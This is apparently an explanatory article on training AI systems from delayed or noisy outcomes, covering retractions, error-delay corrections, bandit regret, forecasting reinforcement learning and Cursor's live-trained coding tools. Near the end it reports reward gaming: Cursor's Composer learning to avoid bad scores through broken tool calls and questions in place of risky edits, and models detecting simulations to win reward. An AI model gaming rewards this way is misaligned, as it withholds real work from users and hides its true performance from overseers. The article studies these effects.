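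Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, measured repeat contact separately when they deployed a support agent for a customer referral program. In a randomized test against an older scripted bot, the agent raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%. The share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Among the conversations that experts reviewed, 9.3% of the agent's and 25.9% of the old bot's contained at least one error.

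Repeat contact is therefore a noisy signal. If the reviewed conversations were typical, about two thirds of the customers who returned after talking to the agent had received no wrong answer, even if every error brought a customer back. The 48-hour window also misses errors that customers notice later. For example, experts found that the agent had failed to tell customers when a bonus would be paid, which a customer may not notice until the expected money fails to arrive. Stoianov and colleagues turned the experts' findings into automatic checks and used ten of these checks as penalties in training.

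### Retracted research

A journal can publish a correction for a minor flaw or retract a paper that readers should no longer rely on. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analyzed 46,087 retractions. The time from publication to retraction differed greatly between publishers:

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median days to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 17.7 | 41 |
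| Hindawi | 320.0 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 4.0 | 558 |
| Springer Nature | 9.1 | 643 |
| Wiley | 6.2 | 940 |
| PLoS | 26.8 | 1,568 |

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found a mean delay of 918 days, about two and a half years, in a separate set of 15,461 retracted articles. *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023) found that 90% of retractions come within ten years of publication and that the longest delay was 30 years.

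Retraction rates do not measure how often papers are wrong. Hindawi's high rate partly reflects mass retractions after its new owner investigated fraudulent papers, and Oppenlaender warns that a paper without a retraction may still have problems. A retraction also does not always mean that a finding is false. About 31% of the notices cited plagiarism, and a copied result may be true. A developer who trains a model on retractions should therefore use the stated reason, but many IEEE notices do not give one.

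Models often fail to recognize retractions that journals have already published. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models wrongly described the papers as not retracted 82% to 88% of the time. They raised at most 55 false alarms among 34,070 valid papers, but a model that nearly always answers "not retracted" would also raise few.

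*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based its answers on the retracted papers 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. None of the three declined to answer a question. Tools made for scientists were no more reliable. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, the best of nine free tools, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly, while three tools marketed for scientific work produced no fully correct set of answers. For known retractions, looking up a paper's status before answering would work sooner than retraining the model.

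### Counting silence as success

When feedback is delayed, an answer that has drawn no complaint may be right, or its error may not have surfaced yet. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, every error eventually surfaces, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. A hidden error then has the same chance of surfacing in the next day, however long it has been hidden. After t days, the share of errors that have surfaced is 1 − e^(−t/30).

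| Age of the answers | Errors that have surfaced | Apparent error rate | Chance that an answer without a complaint is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 30 days | 63% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 90 days | 95% | 9.5% | 0.6% |

A developer who counted answers as correct if no error had been reported after a week would see an error rate of about 2% instead of 10%. This can also make a worse model look better than a more accurate one. If an old model is wrong 5% of the time and its answers are 90 days old, its apparent error rate is about 4.8%. A new model that is wrong 10% of the time would have an apparent error rate of only about 2% after its first week.

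The mistake also affects decisions about abstaining. Suppose λ is 9, so the answer threshold is 90%, and the model is right on 85% of questions about some subject. In week-old logs, its accuracy appears to be about 97%. Even if the developer set λ correctly, a model trained on those logs would answer and lose an average of 0.5 points per question, because the logs overstate p.

### Correcting for errors that have not surfaced

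Advertisers have a similar problem, because a person who clicks on an ad may buy the product weeks later. If a click hasn't led to a purchase (a "conversion"), the person may still buy or may never do so. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) therefore uses two models, one to estimate whether a purchase will ever follow and another to estimate how long it will take. The delay model assumes an exponential distribution and is no longer needed after training, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

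The same method can be applied to errors. Let r be the probability that an answer is wrong and τ the mean delay before an error surfaces. The likelihood of each entry in the log is then:

- Error surfaced after d days: r × e^(−d/τ) / τ
- No error surfaced after t days: (1 − r) + r × e^(−t/τ)

The second expression covers both explanations for silence, that the answer is right or that it is wrong but the error is still hidden. Training adjusts the two models to make the whole log as probable as possible. If all answers are the same age and τ is known, this amounts to dividing the apparent error rate by the share of errors that should have surfaced. In the example, 2.1% divided by 21% gives the true rate of 10%. With 1,000 answers, the estimate is imprecise, because chance alone could move the number of complaints from 21 to between about 12 and 30, which would give estimates between 6% and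 14%.

The correction needs a good estimate of how long complaints take to arrive, which recent data alone cannot provide. An error rate of 5% with a mean delay of 13 days, 10% with 30 days, and 30% with 97 days would each produce about 21 complaints per 1,000 answers in the first week. In all three cases, 11 or 12 of those complaints would arrive in the first half of the week. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to follow some answers for much longer than a week.

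Real delays are often not exponential. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found that developers fix many faults within a week, while most of the others last much longer, up to months or years. The kernel bugs had a mean delay of 138 days and a median of 35, whereas an exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 96. If errors in answers surfaced with the same delays as the kernel bugs, a developer applying the exponential correction on day 35 would assume that 22% had surfaced when half had, and would overestimate the error rate by a factor of more than two. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) dropped the exponential assumption and predicted purchases better on real advertising data.

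Errors that never surface are a more serious problem than those that surface late. An advertiser can correctly record a purchase that never happens as no purchase, but an answer is still wrong if nobody discovers the error. If the true error rate is 10% and half of the errors stay hidden forever, the corrected estimate will settle at 5%, however long the developer waits. Finding the hidden errors requires auditing a random sample of answers, including those that drew no complaints.

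### How delay increases regret

A deployed model must keep choosing between answering and abstaining while earlier results are still missing. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how this delay affects regret, the loss beyond that of the best fixed rule. The delay's effect depends on whether the questions and outcomes follow a stable random pattern or an adversary may choose them.

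Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions a day and learns each result after 30 days, so about 3,000 results are always outstanding. It is choosing between two rules, one of which loses 0.05 points more per question. If outcomes follow a stable pattern, the delay adds at most about 150 points to its regret, whether it answers 10,000 questions or a million.

For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, and each copy takes a new question only after receiving the result for its previous one. With 3,000 results outstanding, this requires 3,001 copies, so each copy handles only three or four of 10,000 questions. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows like √T over T questions, the limit on total regret becomes √3,001 (about 55) times larger.

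Later work improved this limit for bandits. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible regret against an adversary is on the order of √(TK) + √D, where T is the number of questions, K is the number of options, and D is the sum of all the delays, measured in questions. With 10 options and 10,000 questions, that is roughly 316 + 5,500, ignoring constants, compared with about 17,000 for the approach with many copies. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025) proves a similar result for learners that choose from a fixed set of rules based on features of each question.

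A few very long delays need not matter much when outcomes follow a stable pattern. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm whose added regret depends on the median delay rather than the mean. The algorithm works even if some feedback never arrives, as long as feedback is equally likely to go missing for right and wrong answers. If half of the results go missing at random, regret roughly doubles.

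### When wrong answers take longer to reveal

All of these limits assume that the delay does not depend on whether the answer was right. In practice it often does. A user can confirm a working recipe the same evening, while a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until a dispute. The results that arrive first are then a biased sample.

Suppose one version of a model is right 90% of the time and makes obvious mistakes that surface within a day. A second version is right only 80% of the time, but its mistakes are plausible and take months to surface. Users confirm right answers from both versions within a day. After a week, the first version appears to be right 90% of the time and the second 100%. Training on these early results would favor plausible errors over obvious ones, even if the model isn't exploiting the measuring period.

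Lancewicki and colleagues handle this bias by keeping a wider margin of uncertainty around each option. Their added regret depends on how long it takes for a share 1 − Δ/4 of the feedback to arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between the best option and any other. For a gap of 0.1, that share is 97.5%. If delays are exponential and average 30 days, 97.5% of the feedback takes about 111 days to arrive, while half arrives within about 21 days. If more than 2.5% never arrives, the waiting time is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

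Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, reduced how much feedback a learner needs. Han's algorithm needs no reports from the best option, and it tolerates missing feedback from each worse option as long as the missing share is smaller than the gap between that option's average reward and the best option's. If the missing share can equal the gap, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the missing feedback can hide the whole difference between the options. In an extreme case, a model that is wrong 10% of the time and whose errors all stay hidden has the same record as one that is never wrong.

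Sometimes the delay is itself the loss, as when a wrong answer leaves a service offline until someone repairs it. Ten hours into the outage, the loss is already at least ten hours, so the learner has evidence about λ before the outage ends. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proved that when the delay is the loss, the added regret depends on the shortest average delay among the options, rather than on the longest possible delay.

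### Finding the answer that caused a failure

Working out which decision caused a long project to fail is a problem researchers call credit assignment. A reward based only on the final result treats every step alike, so if one bad answer among 200 ruins a project, training also makes the 199 good answers less probable.

Project outcomes can eventually show which types of question the model gets wrong more often, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a project succeeds only if all 200 answers are right, and each is normally right 99.5% of the time. About 37% of projects would succeed. If one of the 200 questions is of a type that the model gets right only 90% of the time, the success rate falls to about 33%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 2,900 projects with such a question and 2,900 without, while an expert who checked 100 answers to that type of question would find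 about ten errors.

Examining failed projects individually is also difficult. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find this step in failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the mistake step in only 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the mistake step. People can label the logs instead, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous.

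Some training methods assign credit to individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole attempt with comparisons of single steps, and weights the two according to how improbable the output was under the model. This method had the highest average success rates among those compared on simulated household and shopping tasks. But when a model is overconfident, its probabilities are an unreliable guide to which step caused a failure, because it may have made the decisive mistake with high confidence.

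A bad outcome may also result from the user's decision. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver on time, and the user cancels the backup order. If the delivery fails, the user may lose a lot of money, but 30% of such forecasts should fail even if the model is perfectly calibrated. One failure is therefore only weak evidence about p, though the money lost is evidence about this user's λ. If the model had advised keeping the backup order, penalizing its answer would discourage good advice. A developer can tell these cases apart only if the log records what the model advised and what the user did.

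An answer can be wrong because the model relied on a source that was reasonable to trust at the time. If a journal retracts a paper a year after the model cited it, the model should stop repeating the finding, but it has little reason to become less confident in everything from the same publisher. At Elsevier, only about four papers in 10,000 have been retracted. If the retraction came before the answer, the model or its search tool should have caught it. To tell these cases apart, the training record needs the date of the answer, the date of the retraction and the evidence the model had.

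Stoianov and colleagues use this distinction in their support agent's reward, which checks each claim against the evidence that the agent retrieved. They do not treat human operators' replies as an answer key, because operators can see records that the agent cannot. They could fully verify only 74.8% of 8,680 claims from those replies using the agent's knowledge base and tool records. They used the remaining claims to find gaps in the documentation and tools. About half concerned missing or incomplete customer records, which training could not have supplied.

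## Training on forecasts once the event has happened

Complaints, reverts and retractions may come late or never, but a forecast has a date on which anyone can check it. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June 30, the result is public on July 1, whether or not a user noticed anything wrong. A proper scoring rule then turns the probability and the result into a reward. Forecasting is therefore the clearest test of whether a model can learn from delayed outcomes how sure to be.

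### One day in the loop

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts and trains every day. At 20:00, it gives a model a batch of yes-or-no questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model makes four separate attempts at each question, each time searching the web at least once, reasoning and stating a probability. The system stores these attempts. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, gives each attempt a reward equal to minus its Brier score, and updates the model's weights with GRPO.

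Suppose the four attempts give forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the true chance is 20%. The table shows each attempt's reward relative to the group's average.

| Stated probability | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens | Average over many such questions | Same average, dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | +0.035 | +0.43 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.045 | +0.39 |
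| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.23 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.115 | −1.05 |

Training on a single outcome can reinforce a bad forecast. If the event happens, training favors the 60% forecast, even though it was the furthest from the true chance. Over many similar questions, the luck averages out, and training most reinforces the 20% forecast, which is closest to the true chance.

The last column shows the effect of dividing by the spread of rewards, as standard GRPO does. The division shrinks the rare large loss from an overconfident forecast more than the frequent small gains. The 10% forecast then gains the most, so training pushes the model's forecasts below the true chance.

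*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that after standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the team removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Adding penalties for such text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

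### Learning from events that are already over

Waiting for events to happen makes training slow. *OpenForecaster*, an article about one training project, estimates that getting a useful signal would take at least weeks. Most projects therefore use past events that happened after the model's training data ends. The developer shows the model only news from before a chosen date and asks it to forecast what happened next.

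Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events and the prices reflect the crowd's estimate of how likely each event is. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the questions in chronological order, using each question only once because repeated passes made the model memorize the outcomes. For their best result, they added about 100,000 automatically written questions and combined seven forecasts per question. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, measured within groups of similar forecasts.

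| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The trained model was more accurate than o1, which is probably much larger, but the market was far more accurate than either.

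In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), much of the same group, then trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news. They used the log score as the reward and limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that one confident mistake could not produce an enormous penalty. A separate model with access to later news determined each outcome. The training forecasts all dated from before February 2025, and the test forecasts from that month or later. The two test sets were 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and 500 generated questions.

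| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Taking the median of seven forecasts hardly helped, so the improvement did not come from averaging out noise. But before training, the model was barely better than always forecasting 50%, and it could have improved a lot just by learning how rarely such events happen. If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved as "yes", forecasting 23% every time would also score about 0.18, with no calibration error. The paper compares the trained model with other models but not with a constant forecast.

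*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. It uses a log score on which always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always giving the previous tournament's rate of "yes" outcomes, 18.8%, would have earned 22.3. The model earned 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. The model therefore learned more than the usual rate of "yes", but the article doesn't report calibration error.

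The dates of the questions also weaken the Mantic result. The training questions run to December 2025, while the test questions come from the second quarter of that year. The model may therefore have learned from events that happened after the ones it had to forecast.

Past questions can also reveal their own answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write questions from about 250,000 news articles and another to select the best ones. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecasts worse, perhaps because the model learned to look for leaked answers. The team removed the leaks and kept about 52,000 questions.

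### Learning while the outcome is still unknown

Live training rules out most leaks, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Han and colleagues trained three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions a day for eight days. They then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions on the same day, so later versions had no advantage from fresher news. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numeric questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions.

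Over five days, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of each day's questions because it still couldn't retrieve their outcomes the next evening. If that share was the same throughout, about 2,600 of the 4,000 questions contributed to training.

Han and colleagues describe this as wasted computation and training signal, but it could also bias the forecasts. Suppose 200 of the 500 events happen and 300 don't. A news report may quickly confirm that a company has announced a merger, but it can take longer to confirm that it hasn't. If the system finds 80% of the "yes" outcomes by the next evening but only 54% of the "no" outcomes, it keeps 160 "yes" questions and 162 "no" questions, and discards 36% of the batch. About 50% of the events it keeps happened, compared with 40% of the full batch, so training would teach the model to overestimate the probability of such events by about ten percentage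 points.

The bias could also go the other way, because a postponed vote may have no result to retrieve, and discarding such cases would hide how often votes are postponed. Sources that publish slowly would also influence the model less than weather services or markets, which publish promptly. If outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to whether the event happened, losing them only slows learning.

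A test that omits unresolved questions would not reveal this bias. The daily benchmark in *FutureWorld* waits two days instead of one, which recovers more outcomes, but it still excludes questions that remain unresolved after that. Since the system already stores its forecasts, it could keep checking for outcomes and train on those forecasts later, using the corrections for delay described earlier.

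Turtel, Franklin and colleagues guarded against a related problem in their test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early if it happens, while a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. Selecting from all resolved questions would therefore tend to favor those with "yes" answers.

The live models could also find prediction markets through their searches, so part of their improvement may have come from learning to copy the crowd. Han and colleagues leave this open. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) found that hiding market prices worsened several models' Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, more than any training effect they measured.

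Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 past Polymarket questions, with filters that blocked pages published after the forecast date. The model chose its own searches, so training could also reward better research. When the model was not shown market prices, training reduced its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score after training was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools. Both were worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, so the trained model's forecasts were still not useful on their own. The questions were difficult, with market prices between 10% and 90%, but the market scored 0.189.

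*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports a similar sequence in later live training. It trains a model in several rounds, each on newly resolved events, and finds that calibration improves before accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether the model's top answer is right, so lowering the model's confidence in that answer from 90% to 70% changes its calibration but not its accuracy.

Success on past questions may not carry over to a live competition. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a bot that used a fine-tuned version of o4-mini in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. It averaged more points than a simpler bot on numeric questions (14.59 against 9.25) but fewer on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 against 2.4). The sample was small, and the bot also used several cooperating agents, so fine-tuning may not explain the differences.

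### Why a forecaster never needs to abstain

Forecasting avoids the one-sided feedback that makes abstention hard to learn. Once the outcome of an event is known, a developer can score any probability the model gave, even if no user saw it. The developer can therefore store a forecast, show the user "I don't know" and still train on the outcome. The outcome is public and usually independent of the model, although a widely read forecast can change some events. An ordinary factual answer can be scored only if someone checks it.

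A yes-or-no forecaster has no reason to abstain, because it can answer 50% when it has no information. The reward schemes also discourage abstaining. During training, Han and colleagues gave a missing or unreadable forecast a reward of −1, the same as for certainty about the wrong outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used the same penalty. Afifi and colleagues gave a missing or unreadable forecast 0.55, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0.75. In their experiment, training raised the share of questions with a forecast from 79% to about 100%.

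Open-ended questions are closer to ordinary use. Chandak and colleagues ask, for example, who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. The model gives one answer and a confidence q, and scores 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0.

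If an answer is 10% likely to be right, an honest guess therefore scores only 0.01 more on average than saying "Unknown". When this score was the only reward, the model said "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for a right answer, which raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11. The model then said "Unknown" in about 4% of samples, and its accuracy improved without its Brier score getting worse.

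The extra point encourages guessing, as an ordinary exam does. Unlike an exam, the reward still favors reporting confidence honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. A developer could therefore let the model guess during training and hide low-confidence answers afterwards. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing answers below 10% confidence with "I do not know", but don't report testing this rule. A 10% threshold implies a penalty λ of 1/9 for errors, so it would suit a trivia game better than medical advice.

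*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) tested whether existing agents can use feedback to decide when and how confidently to forecast. It replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day and asked agents 330 open-ended questions, which they could answer, revise or skip. A skipped question scored 0. A calibrated forecaster would expect at least 0 on every question, so a clearly negative average is a sign of miscalibration. GPT-5.5 did best and got 25% of the questions right. The open-weight models, run in their recommended setups, averaged below 0, which is worse than if they had skipped every question. One of them, Qwen3.6 Plus, scored below 0 even though it forecast only 36.7% of the questions.

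In another run, every agent started from Qwen's poor forecasts. As questions resolved, the agents saw the outcomes and their own negative scores. Most improved, but none reached an average score of 0 by the end, even though setting their remaining probabilities to zero would have prevented further losses. The agents could write notes, but their weights did not change, so the experiment tests adaptation during use and gives little evidence about what training on the same outcomes would achieve.

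A trading simulation by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues comes closer to testing abstention with a real error cost. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 56 cents, including fees. The buyer gains 44 cents if the event happens and loses 56 cents if it doesn't. λ is the loss divided by the gain, 56/44 or about 1.27, so the answer threshold is 56%, the same as the price.

In a simulation, the trained model bet a total of $433 across all 1,265 questions and made a profit of $52. Almost all of the profit came from questions to which the market gave a probability between 40% and 60%. The team also tried betting only when the expected gain exceeded the model's average calibration error. This kept almost all of the profit and avoided the group of bets that lost money overall. The model had not been trained to decline bets, but its probabilities were good enough for the team to choose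 which bets to skip with a simple rule.

A market price supplies λ, but most questions put to an assistant have no market price, and the outcome alone doesn't reveal λ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consequences of errors also differ between fields, so one measure of error cannot compare a badly calibrated probability, a late warning and a losing trade.

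### From future events to present facts

Some of what a model learns from forecasting carries over to questions about existing knowledge. Chandak and colleagues tested their trained model, without search, on SimpleQA and two exams covering science and other subjects, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Calibration improved on all three. An earlier version of the project, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA. These results are the best evidence that training on news outcomes can improve a model's estimate of p beyond forecasting. They don't show that the model abstains at the right times, since that also requires a threshold suited to the user.

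Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's answers to related questions about events up to 2028 were consistent with each other. Training improved the model's consistency on most of the ten checks, but made it worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. The measured inconsistency on that check rose by 46%.

The internal activations of a model trained on outcomes may also contain better information about its reliability than its stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter forecaster that its developer, Eternis, had trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers built a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate whether its answer will prove right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's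 stated confidence.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was largest among confident answers. Answers given with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. With λ at 3, a developer who correctly set the threshold at 75% would show both groups of answers when they should be withheld, losing an average of 0.2 points per answer on the first group and 1.24 on the second.

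The probe also learned from resolved questions, so it is another way to use delayed outcomes, and it leaves the language model unchanged. It worked on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model the team had not trained. The probe's calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the model's stated confidence. A model can therefore contain useful information about p before any training on forecasts.

For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe's advantage was in the size of its probabilities, so rescaling the stated confidence might achieve much of the same improvement. In a test on competition mathematics, with a model already trained for calibration, rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than a probe (0.125 against 0.143). The mathematics probes were trained on mathematics problems with known answers,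 so the test shows that the method works in another field, but not that a probe trained on forecasts would work there.

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning first. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as after full reasoning, and its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's list of candidates, so more reasoning rarely helped. For such questions, a system could use the model's early confidence to decide whether to look for more evidence or abstain before the model writes a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

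## Two coding tools trained on their users' reactions

A programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line of code within seconds, while a forecast can take months to resolve. The company Cursor has trained two models on these reactions while people were using them. Tab, which suggests code as the user types, learned to show nothing when the user would probably reject its suggestion. Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request, learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls and by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor (2026) reported that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the coding product is now called Grok Build.

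### When Tab shows nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. That happens more than 400 million times a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest.

GitHub's Copilot, a competing tool, used a separate filter in about 2022 to decide whether to show a suggestion. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* describes the filter as a simple statistical model that estimated the chance that the user would accept a suggestion, based on 11 features such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion with less than a 15% estimated chance of being accepted. Cursor instead trained Tab itself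 to decide whether to show a suggestion.

In a simplified version of the reward, Tab gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when p is above 25%. The penalty for a rejection is a third of the reward for an acceptance, so the error cost λ is 1/3, and λ/(1 + λ) gives the same threshold. Training makes a suggestion more probable if users accept it 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.15, and less probable if they accept it 10% of the time, for an average reward of −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and allows for suggestions at several places in the code.

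Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, so Tab never has to output p. The gradient calculation assumes that the actions came from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. According to ZenML, releasing a version and gathering enough data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

This design builds λ into the model's weights. ZenML notes that it might be easier to debug and maintain a system that instead trains the model to give calibrated confidence scores and applies a threshold afterwards. A programmer who dislikes interruptions could also set a higher threshold without retraining the model.

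Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 suggestions over the same period and reject 49 instead of 70.

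Acceptance rates rise when a model withholds its worst suggestions, even if the rest are no better, and ZenML points out that the published figures do not separate this effect from an improvement in the suggestions themselves. Withholding 21% of suggestions could raise the acceptance rate by at most 1/0.79 − 1, or 26.6%, and only if users would have rejected every one of them. The reported increase is slightly larger, so if both models faced similar requests, the new one probably made better suggestions too, although that improvement could have come from other changes to the model.

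One-sided feedback is also less of a problem for Tab than for a chatbot. When Tab shows nothing, the programmer keeps typing, and Tab's developers could compare the resulting code with the withheld suggestion. In a discussion summarized by ZenML, members of Cursor's team were enthusiastic about a related idea, a reward model that can see what the user did after a suggestion.

Other developers can try the same kind of training. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents a system that updates a code-completion model based on which suggestions users accept or reject, then tests whether the updated model's acceptance rate has risen before deploying it.

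### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer's work is harder to score than Tab's. It may read dozens of files and run many commands before it changes anything, and the user may need time to judge the result. Cursor does much of its training in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company had added training on live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Models can also sometimes detect a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that they may then try tricks to get a better reward.

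The live training repeats four steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version. Each round covers billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if no result has become significantly worse.

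The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all of the data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period. Live training of Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response time by 10.3%. Cursor gave no starting rates or margins of error. If 80% of edits had stayed before and the increase was relative, the new figure would be about 82%.

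Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes similar measures that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. One, the "Keep Rate", is the share of an agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals. A language model also reads each user's reply and judges whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as strong evidence of success, and pasting in a crashed program's error report as reliable evidence of failure.

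### Broken tool calls that escaped a bad score

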